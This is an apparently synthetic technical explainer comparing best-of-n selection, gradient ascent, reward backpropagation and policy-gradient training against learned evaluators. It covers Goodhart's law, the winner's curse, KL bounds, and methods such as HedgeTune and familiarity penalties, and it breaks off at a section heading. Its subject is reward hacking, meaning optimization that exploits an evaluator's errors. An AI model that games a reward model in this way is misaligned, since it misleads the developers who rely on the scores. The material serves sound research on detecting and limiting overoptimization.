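# Gradient-Based Optimization versus Best-of-n Selection against Learned Evaluators

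## Learned evaluators and the ways to optimize against them

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores an output, an action or an input. Developers build one when the quality they care about is expensive to measure. OpenAI explains that judging whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human work, so the company trains a model to predict the human judgment and optimizes the prediction instead. Developers can use an evaluator to search for high-scoring outputs or to train another model to produce them. Some of the highest scores will result from the evaluator's mistakes, and the search method may affect which mistakes turn up. One method is to draw many outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Another is to follow the evaluator's gradient, which shows how to change an output to raise its score.

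### Three evaluators and the sources of their errors

Language-model developers use reward models, which learn to reproduce human choices between answers. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r, the answer's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard recipe in full. The recipe assumes that a labeller prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores, so the score has no natural zero, and adding 5 to every answer's score does not change the probabilities or the loss.

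In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. A critic Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward of taking action a in state s, and a second network, the actor π, chooses the actions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes how the critic learns by regression towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which is the reward just received plus an estimate for the next state s′, with the estimate discounted by a factor γ. That estimate comes from a slightly older copy of the critic. A critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates, and an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

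An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a probability for each category. Its developers train it to label photographs, but anyone who wants a picture of a goldfish can treat the goldfish probability as a score and look for images that raise it.

All three models fit a flexible function to a limited set of examples, and errors arise in several ways. Lambert distinguishes approximation error, where the model cannot represent the preferences, from estimation error, where it overfits the data it has. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance at predicting the preferred answer. The source of the examples also matters. The classifier was trained on photographs, the reward model on answers from some earlier language model, and the critic on actions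 that earlier actors took. Training does little to constrain the score on inputs far from those examples.

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical pattern tends to break down once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, two of which require only a fixed proxy and pressure to raise it. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high measurement also selects for positive errors, and this happens with any imperfect measure. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the relationship seen in the original data no longer holds. The causal variant involves interventions that break the link between measure and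 goal, and the adversarial variant involves other agents with their own goals.

### Proxy score, true score and distance from the start

Let U be the evaluator's score, or proxy score, and let V be the true score, the quality the evaluator should measure. The error is W = U − V, so an answer that deserves 1.8 and receives 3.0 has an error of 1.2. Optimization acts only on U, which it can raise by raising V, by raising W, or by raising W more than it lowers V.

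Overoptimization is the stage at which U still rises while V falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model scores better on the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score by exploiting the evaluator's errors. Lambert's examples include long, confident but unhelpful answers, and repeated rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score.

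Learned evaluators exist because measuring V is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the source of true values. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. They could then easily compute both U and V for any answer. This setup is less realistic because the gold model is itself a neural network, and its labels may be easier to imitate than human judgments.

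Optimization starts from a base distribution, the distribution of outputs that the generator produces before anyone optimizes against the evaluator. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far an optimized distribution π has moved from the base distribution π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₓ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. OpenAI illustrates the scale with someone who draws from the base distribution until an output lands in a chosen subset. The distribution of outputs selected this way diverges from the base by minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. If that probability is one in a hundred, the divergence is about 4.6 nats.

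### Four procedures

**Best-of-n** draws n candidates from a generator, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It uses only the ranking, so doubling every score, or any other change that preserves their order, leaves the choice the same. Selection doesn't update the generator, so candidates for the next prompt come from the same base distribution. If ties are negligible, the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the base distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

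**Input-gradient ascent** changes the scored input directly, without using the generator. The input gradient ∇ₓU is the derivative of the score with respect to every component of the input, such as every pixel of an image. Each step replaces x with x + η∇ₓU(x), where η is a small step size. Best-of-n gets one number from each scored candidate, while one gradient computation on an image with a million pixel values gives a million numbers, one for each value, whose signs show which direction of change raises the score. Since U = V + W, the gradient is the sum of the gradients of V and W, and the two cannot be separated from the sum alone. Text consists of discrete symbols, which cannot be changed by small amounts, so this procedure does not apply to it directly.

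**Reward backpropagation** sends the same input gradient further back, into the weights of whatever produced the input. Suppose a generator with weights θ turns random noise ε into an output x = g(ε, θ). The chain rule then gives

∇_θ U(x) = ∇ₓU(x) · ∇_θ g(ε, θ)

The first factor shows how the output should change, and the second shows which weights would change it that way. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, call this the pathwise estimator because it follows the path from weights to output to score. It requires a differentiable evaluator. Developers of image generators use it, as do designers of actor-critic systems such as DDPG and TD3. In these systems, the actor's update multiplies the actor's derivatives by the critic's gradient with respect to the action, as *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) describes.

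**Policy-gradient training** also changes the generator's weights, but it treats the evaluator as a black box. It samples outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the generator produces x with probability p_θ(x), the identity ∇p = p∇log p turns the gradient of the expected score into

∇_θ E[U(x)] = E[U(x) ∇_θ log p_θ(x)]

The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the generator's log-probability. U enters as a plain number, so the evaluator could even be a person. Statisticians call ∇_θ log p_θ(x) the score function, which is unrelated to the evaluator's score. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) lists "likelihood ratio" and "REINFORCE" as other names for the same estimator. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the best-known version in language-model training, adds a clipping rule that limits how much each update can change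 the probability of a sampled output. It usually also trains a value function, similar to the critic, to judge whether a score was better than expected, but it never differentiates this function with respect to the output.

A small example shows how closely backpropagation and the policy gradient are related. Suppose the generator draws x from a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and variance 1, the evaluator's score is U(x) = x², and μ is the only trainable weight. The expected score is μ² + 1, so its gradient is 2μ = 2. From a single sample, backpropagation estimates this gradient as 2x, and the policy gradient estimates it as x²(x − μ). Both estimates average 2, but the variance is 4 for backpropagation and 30 for the policy gradient. Mohamed and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, both methods give unbiased estimates of the same gradient. Backpropagation can have the higher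 variance when the evaluator's score changes very sharply.

This makes it harder to say why using the input gradient should matter. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) argue in *ReDiF*, a paper on speeding up image generators, that backpropagation follows the input gradient exactly each time, even where this raises the score without improving the image. Policy-gradient training, they say, follows the gradient only on average, with random sampling smoothing it and clipping limiting each update. They add that policy-gradient training can still lead to reward hacking. The argument is plausible, but part of it concerns randomness more than gradients, because backpropagation through an equally random generator follows the same smoothed slope on average. The contrast is sharpest when the generator or actor is deterministic, as the actor is in DDPG.

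| Procedure | What it takes from the evaluator | What it changes | Do its effects accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Ranking of n candidates | The choice of candidate | No |
| Input-gradient ascent | Input gradient | One input | Over the steps on that input, then no further |
| Reward backpropagation | Input gradient | Weights of the generator or actor | Yes, over the whole of training |
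| Policy gradient | Scores | Weights of the generator | Yes, over the whole of training |

The usual names hide some of these differences. The "deterministic policy gradient" behind DDPG is reward backpropagation, since it differentiates the critic with respect to the action. "Rejection sampling" is ambiguous. Gao and colleagues use it as a synonym for best-of-n, while Lambert reserves it for a procedure that fine-tunes the generator on the winning candidates. This fine-tuning needs only a ranking from the evaluator, but it changes the generator's weights, and its effects accumulate if the developer repeats it. Image-generation researchers classify their methods more carefully. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) divides them by whether they need a differentiable reward. AlignProp and DRaFT need one, while the policy-gradient methods DDPO and DPOK do not.

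Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO. As the table shows, these procedures differ in whether their effects accumulate, but neither uses the input gradient. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether following that gradient is especially dangerous.

### How far a method gets, and what it delivers there

Asking which method exploits the evaluator more combines two questions. The first is how high a proxy score each method can attain. The second is how high V is among outputs with the same U.

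Comparing the true scores of two methods can mislead when their proxy scores differ. Suppose that best-of-16 raises the average proxy score from 0 to 2 and the true score from 0 to 1.5, while a thousand gradient steps raise the proxy score to 8 and the true score only to 0.5. Best-of-n with an enormous n might also have a true score of 0.5 by the time its proxy score reached 8, in which case the gradient method did worse only because it optimized the proxy further. Conversely, a gradient method stopped after a few steps can look harmless beside a long best-of-n search, even if it gives a lower true score at every proxy score that both reach.

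Matching the methods on KL divergence does not solve this. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a given amount of optimization or overoptimization, and they conclude that KL should not be used to compare different methods. A generator can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding very little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted true score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. KL is unusable for a deterministic actor, because a distribution concentrated on a single point has infinite KL divergence from any continuous base distribution.

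Comparing the methods at equal effort is no better. Tighkhorshid and colleagues gave backpropagation and policy-gradient training the same reward, starting point and budget, and compared final image quality. This helps a practitioner choose a method for that budget, but it doesn't show whether the losing method exploited the reward's errors or simply learned more slowly. They also note that their backpropagation runs used a deterministic sampling chain and a truncated backward pass. OpenAI reports a similar problem with WebGPT, its system for answering questions using a web browser. Best-of-64 beat the model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

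Comparing two methods at the same proxy score is the cleanest way to test whether they exploit an evaluator's errors differently. The comparison requires the same evaluator for both methods, or at least a common scale; Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained generator averaged zero. Both methods must also be able to reach the chosen score. If one in a billion candidates from the base distribution exceeds some score, best-of-n needs roughly a billion draws to get there, while a gradient method may pass it in a few dozen steps. At scores too high for best-of-n to reach in practice, an experimenter can measure the gradient method's results but has no best-of-n results to compare them with.

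## How best-of-n selection exploits an evaluator's errors

Because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, its effect on the base distribution follows from a short calculation.

### The distribution of the winners

Let F(x) be the quantile of output x, meaning the fraction of base-distribution outputs that score no higher than x. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, a random candidate's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is the largest of n such numbers. It lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, and differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The winners therefore have the distribution

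πₙ(x) = π₀(x) · n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹

Best-of-10 selection makes an output at the very top of the evaluator's ranking ten times as likely as it is in a single draw, and an output at the median about fifty times less likely. Best-of-n never multiplies an output's probability by more than n, whatever errors the evaluator makes. If the base distribution produces some kind of output once in a billion draws, best-of-1,000 returns it at most about once in a million.

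The KL divergence is the average of the multiplier's logarithm over the winners, or log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For a uniform u, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest −log u of the n candidates, and the smallest of n such numbers averages 1/n. So E[log u] = −1/n and

KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For large n, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original distribution is almost one nat less than log n. OpenAI points out that one might guess log n, because best-of-n roughly samples from the top 1/n of the original distribution. The exact value is lower because about 37% of the time none of the n candidates comes from the top 1/n, so the winner comes from below it.

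Many papers apply this formula to language models, whose outputs are discrete. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for discrete outputs the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1. Best-of-n can at most return 1 every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing. The problem mostly disappears for long answers, because the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is within 0.02 nats of the true divergence at n = 100. Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner outscores a fresh draw from the base distribution with probability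 at most n/(n + 1). This limit is already 91% at n = 10, so a win rate measured with the proxy itself can't rise much further at larger n.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the true score V and the error W are independent standard normal variables. The evaluator is unbiased, since its average error over base outputs is zero. The proxy score U = V + W has a standard deviation of √2, and the expected maximum of n draws is about 2.18 for n = 10, 3.55 for n = 100 and 4.58 for n = 1,000. Because V and W have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given U. The winner's expected true score and expected error are therefore both about 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29 for these three values of n.

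Even an evaluator with no bias on typical outputs overrates the outputs that best-of-n selects, and overrates them more as n grows. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders may estimate an item's value correctly on average, but the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it.

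The curse alone does not make a larger n harmful. In this example the true score V keeps rising with n, and best-of-n achieves about 71% of the gain from selecting on V directly. A noisier evaluator lowers that share without reversing the trend. If the error's standard deviation were three times the true score's, V would make up only a tenth of the winner's U but would still rise with n. This effect, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, is a reason to discount the winner's score, but not to draw fewer candidates, except to save compute.

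The example depends on the error having the same spread for good and bad outputs, and on its having the thin tails of a normal distribution. (With sufficiently heavy tails, W can account for almost all of an extreme score.) *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) drops the first assumption. It considers tasks where every answer is right or wrong and each group's scores are normal. Suppose that right answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong answers have the wider spread, σ_w > σ_c. Best-of-n then improves at first, because right answers score higher on average, and later degrades, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

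n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, the crossover comes near n = 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 instead, it comes near n = 7, although the approximation is crude at such small n. A modest difference in how consistently the evaluator scores right and wrong answers can therefore change the safe range of n by a factor of several hundred.

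### A rare flaw

Some errors affect only a few outputs but are very large on those. Suppose that in the normal example, one output in 10,000 has a true score of 0, the average for the base distribution, but the evaluator scores these outputs above all others. Best-of-n then returns one of them whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = 1/10,000.

| n | KL (nats) | Winner's U, no flaw | Winner's V, no flaw | Chance of returning the flaw | Winner's V with the flaw |
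|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63% | 1.00 |

The true score now peaks near n = 1,000 and then falls sharply. At n = 10,000, the winner is on average slightly worse than at n = 10, despite requiring a thousand times as many samples. If the flawed output were harmful instead of mediocre, the peak would come earlier.

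Ordinary testing would probably miss this flaw. It changes the evaluator's accuracy on random outputs by only about 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Best-of-n with n = 10,000 finds an example most of the time. If n is far below 1/p, the search rarely samples an example, so the flaw hardly matters, however badly the evaluator misjudges those outputs.

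### True score as a function of n

Both examples are cases of a more general relationship. Let Q(u) be the average true score of base outputs at proxy quantile u. The expected true score of best-of-n depends only on this curve and on n. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes the effect of one more candidate:

E[Vₙ₊₁] − E[Vₙ] = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

Here Vₙ is the true score of the best-of-n winner. The extra candidate helps if the weighted average slope of Q is positive, where the weight uⁿ(1 − u) is greatest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of going from 10 candidates to 11 therefore depends mostly on the slope around the 91st percentile, while the effect of going from 1,000 to 1,001 depends on the slope around the 99.9th. Good results at small n thus provide little evidence about large n.

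Khalaf and colleagues conclude that, for any bounded true score, the expected true score under best-of-n is either monotone in n or has exactly one turning point. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking. Their theorem covers families of distributions, indexed by a strength of optimization θ, that meet two conditions. Raising θ must shift probability towards higher quantiles u, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u. The derivative of the log-density with respect to θ must also increase with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions with θ = n, because raising n from n₁ to n₂ gives a density ratio of (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), and the derivative is 1/n + log u.

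The theorem is too broad as stated. Its proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. A counterexample is Q(u) = 0.2 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and positive. The expected true score rises from 0.57 at n = 1 to 0.64 at n = 2, falls to 0.26 near n = 40, and then climbs towards 0.7. An evaluator could behave like this if it overrated a class of poor outputs but ranked a few excellent ones above them. The conclusion holds if Q has at most one turning point. *Whether or Where?* explains that averaging over the winner's quantile cannot create changes of direction that the curve lacks. A single peak in n is therefore plausible for many evaluators, but not inevitable.

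Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose n. Their method, HedgeTune, requires a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles, estimates Q from the pairs, and solves

∫ Q(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left-hand side is the derivative of the expected true score with respect to n, so the solution is the point where increasing n stops raising that score. HedgeTune rounds it to a whole number. The true scores can come from a stronger model or a reward model that takes too much compute for routine use, and HedgeTune is calibrated only once. In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and reversed the evaluator's ranking at the top of the scale. In another, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them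 on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. HedgeTune located the peak wherever the true score rose and then fell.

The method's reliability depends on its sample of true scores. Someone calibrating on 1,000 outputs from the rare-flaw example would usually see no flaw, conclude that Q keeps rising with n, and set n as high as the budget allowed. OpenAI describes an estimator that reuses a single pool of outputs for every n up to the pool's size. It weights each output by the share of size-n subsets in which that output would be selected. One set of true scores then gives the whole curve, though the estimates for the largest values of n depend on only a handful of outputs.

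### What the base distribution must contain

Choosing n well cannot help much if the base distribution rarely produces good outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this limit in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They compare a selection method with some better distribution π* that one would like to match. Coverage measures how far π* lies from what the base distribution already offers:

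C = E_{x∼π*}[π*(x)/π₀(x)]

If π* consists of the best 1% of base outputs, then C = 100. A small C means good coverage. Let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on base outputs. Any method that samples and scores outputs will, in some cases, have an expected true score at least ε√C/4 below that of π*, however much computation it uses. The evaluator can be accurate on typical outputs and still be wrong about the rare ones that π* produces.

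For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall, up to a constant factor and once n is large enough relative to C, by

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

where true scores run from 0 to R. The first term reflects the risk that the n candidates include nothing as good as π* would give, and it shrinks as n grows. The second reflects the evaluator's errors, and it grows. It follows from the limit on the multiplier: selection that makes no output more than n times likelier can raise the root-mean-square error by a factor of at most √n. With scores from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000.

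These are worst cases, and the worst error depends on n. An evaluator that is off by 1 on one output in 10,000 has ε = 0.01, and the loss at n = 100 is only about 0.01. An evaluator that is off by 0.1 on one output in 100 also has ε = 0.01, but the loss at n = 100 could be about 0.06. The most damaging error is one that occurs in roughly one of every n candidates. Average error on the base distribution doesn't distinguish between these two evaluators, so a developer can't use it to determine which n is safe.

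Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed bound for best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the limit for an ideal method shrinks as ε. Huang and colleagues prove that this gap exists in the worst case. It arises because n has to be large enough to find good outputs but small enough to avoid the evaluator's mistakes. The gap closes, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter form of coverage, in which π* never raises any output's probability by more than a fixed factor.

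InferenceTimePessimism is an alternative to best-of-n in which drawing more candidates makes the sampling more accurate without making the selection greedier. It aims to return output x with probability π₀(x)·max(0, (U(x) − λ)/β), where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's weight grows only linearly with its score. With the right β, the method achieves the ideal rate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's levelled off.

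The practical advantage over a well-tuned best-of-n is doubtful. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that in those experiments tuned best-of-n mostly did better, or did as well with fewer samples. (Block worked on both papers.) They argue that the theory used the wrong measures of error and success. Because reward models learn from comparisons, Sriraman and Block measure an evaluator's error by how often it ranks two base outputs incorrectly, and success by how often the selected output beats a base output. By these measures, tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

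The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on how much harm a bad output could do. In a win rate, a dangerous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. That is reasonable for ranking chatbots on style. Where a rare output could do great harm, expected true score is the better measure, and the less favourable result applies.

### Selecting less greedily

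Sriraman and Block also propose a change that keeps extra candidates from making the result worse. Their method draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M by proxy score. Once N is well above M, this amounts to sampling from the top 1/M of the base distribution, so no output becomes more than about M times as likely, however large N gets. In the rare-flaw example, sampling from the top 1% would return a flawed output about 1% of the time whether N was 1,000 or 1,000,000, with an expected true score of about 1.87. Someone still has to choose M, which is much the same problem as choosing n.

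Soft best-of-n also chooses probabilistically, selecting each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λU). When λ is zero, the choice is random, and when λ is very large, the method behaves like best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tuned λ in their experiment with the reversed ranking. When the proxy and true scores disagreed only on the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n achieved a true score about 10% higher than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

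Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with evaluators scoring candidate actions for safety and task progress. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. The researchers then fixed the number at 75 and tried four degrees of softness on 60 cases, ten times each. Softness spreads the choice over more candidates but does not identify which high scores are wrong. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of evaluator error, and the researchers describe the benefit of softness as modest.

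Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to set the degree of caution separately for each prompt. They scale proxy scores to between 0 and 1 and estimate how densely candidates cluster near the maximum. If high scores are rare, the method uses exponential weights like those of soft best-of-n. If many candidates score near the top, it moves towards the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism. They tested it on maths, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n's true score typically rose and then fell, the linear rule stopped improving early, and the adaptive rule reached higher peaks than the linear one without best-of-n's later decline. The clustering estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates. A more serious limitation is that the method uses only proxy scores, so when many candidates score near the top, it cannot distinguish an easily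 fooled evaluator from an easy prompt.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Other methods also consider how unusual an output is. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) study versions of best-of-n that subtract a penalty for departing from the base distribution. One version penalizes an answer for differing in meaning from the other candidates. They show that probabilistic selection with a KL divergence penalty is equivalent to maximizing the true score under the worst error in a set that allows larger errors on outputs the base distribution rarely produces. This applies the principle of pessimism, which is to assume that the evaluator has overrated any output it could be badly wrong about. The guarantee holds only if the real error lies within the set. In their experiments, a much cruder penalty based on answer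 length did as well or better, perhaps because evaluators often overrate long answers.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the reward model itself to estimate how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network predicts less accurately on answers unlike those it has seen, so a higher prediction error suggests a less familiar answer. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest reward-model score minus a multiple of this error. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also tested it on MATH-500, which contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy over all n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

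| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removes most of the decline and also raises the peak, so it does more than stop the search early. The reward model's own features are important. When the researchers used features from a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor worked slightly worse, because it learned to predict the features of unusual answers too.

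On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer (bottom row) beat every method that used the reward model's score. The reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that choosing the highest-scoring of 512 candidates gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. Yu and colleagues used a small language model and an older reward model, so these figures show what happens with a weak evaluator and probably overstate the problem for a strong one.

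An answer's familiarity may also be an unusually good guide to its quality on these tasks. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which made it easy to recognize as unusual. A wrong answer in the usual format would be harder to catch. The penalty would also apply equally to excellent and wrong answers in an unusual format.

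## What following the gradient finds that sampling misses

Best-of-n can return only outputs sampled from the base distribution, and it never makes an output more than n times as likely. Input-gradient ascent has no such limit, so it can reach outputs that the generator would almost never produce. What it finds there depends on how the evaluator's error varies across outputs. A linear approximation, in which U and V change at a constant rate in each direction, captures much of the difference between the two methods.

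### Reach

Suppose an output has d components and its score U is linear in them. A step of length r along the gradient raises the score by r‖∇U‖, the most that any step of that length can. A step in a random direction changes it by r‖∇U‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the gradient. The squared cosines of a step's angles with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random step is equally likely to point in any direction, so cos²θ averages 1/d. A typical random step therefore changes the score by only about 1/√d as much as the gradient step does, and half of all random steps lower it.

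For d = 10,000, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image, a typical random step has 1% of the gradient step's effect. The best of 1,000 random steps has about 3%, and the best of a million about 5%, because the expected maximum grows only like √(2 log n). Reaching 10% would take around 10²³ draws.

A gradient step also changes the distribution far more than best-of-n selection does, even when the steps are the same length. Steps drawn from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions are about 100 long. Keeping the best of 1,000 such steps gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original distribution, while shifting the whole distribution by 100 along the gradient gives 5,000 nats.

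The same geometry applies to random changes in a model's weights. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (Parfenov, Evseev et al., 2026) studies methods that train language models without backpropagation. These methods measure the slope of the loss along a random direction, then take a step along it proportional to the slope. When the direction is poorly aligned with the gradient, the measured slope is small and only a small part of the step reduces the loss. The standard bound on the number of steps therefore grows in proportion to d, not √d.

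Random perturbation can still work for a model with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports successful fine-tuning of language models with only 30 random perturbations per update. The method scores each perturbed model and moves the weights by an average of the perturbations, weighted by their scores. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that a model with 7 billion weights moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves along the gradient. This does little harm because most directions have little effect on the model's performance. Averaging and repetition can make up for much of the √d disadvantage, but a single round of best-of-n uses neither.

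A method that can reach more outputs can encounter more of the evaluator's errors. Wahi argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that how far the method exploits those errors also depends on where they lie among the outputs it can reach.

### True score gained per unit of proxy score

To separate reach from exploitation, one can ask how much V rises for each unit by which U rises. For best-of-n, the answer depends on how the base outputs vary. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and which components vary together. For linear scores, the variance of U over base outputs is ∇U·Σ∇U, and its covariance with V is ∇V·Σ∇U. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the average V at a given U lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

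gain in V / gain in U = (∇V·Σ∇U) / (∇U·Σ∇U)

Best-of-n selects only on U, so a winner with a given proxy score is a typical base output with that score. The ratio is therefore the same for every n.

A gradient step η∇U raises the true score V by η∇V·∇U and the proxy score U by η∇U·∇U. The ratio of the first gain to the second is the best-of-n formula with Σ replaced by the identity matrix I. If base outputs vary equally and independently in every direction, both methods therefore gain the same amount of true score per unit of proxy score, though the gradient step may go thirty times as far.

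The methods differ when the generator's outputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose ∇V has norm 1 and lies in directions where the outputs have variance 1, while ∇W has norm 3 and lies in other directions, where the outputs have variance 0.0001. For the gradient step, the share of the rise in U that comes from V is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, and the rest is error. For sampling, V's share is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.0001) = 0.999.

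In this example, the error's standard deviation over base outputs is 0.03, and U and V have a correlation above 0.999, so the evaluator would seem nearly perfect to anyone who tested it on base outputs. Best-of-1,000 raises U by about 3.24, and almost all of that gain is true score. A gradient step that raises U by the same amount raises V by 0.32 and W by 2.92. The step moves the output 0.97 units in the error's direction, which is 97 standard deviations from the generator's average.

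Changing the variances while keeping the gradients fixed can reverse the result.

| Output variance where V rises | Output variance where W rises | V per unit of U, sampling | V per unit of U, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the candidates differ almost entirely in ways that change the evaluator's score but not their true quality, so selection can hardly improve true quality. A generator whose answers are all equally correct but vary in length would produce this pattern if the evaluator gave longer answers higher scores. Yu and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the reward model's error lies in directions that don't affect true reward. Under suitable conditions, their penalty on unfamiliar answers beats plain best-of-n by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √log n.

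When the errors are unrelated to true quality, sampling exploits them to the extent that W varies over base outputs, while the gradient exploits them to the extent that W is steep, even in directions where base outputs never differ. A method can do the same as the gradient without computing a derivative. Adding independent random noise of equal variance to every component of one output, then keeping the highest-scoring result, also makes Σ proportional to I and gives a ratio of 0.10. Best-of-n has an advantage in the first row because its candidates come from the generator.

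### Why errors can be steep where outputs hardly vary

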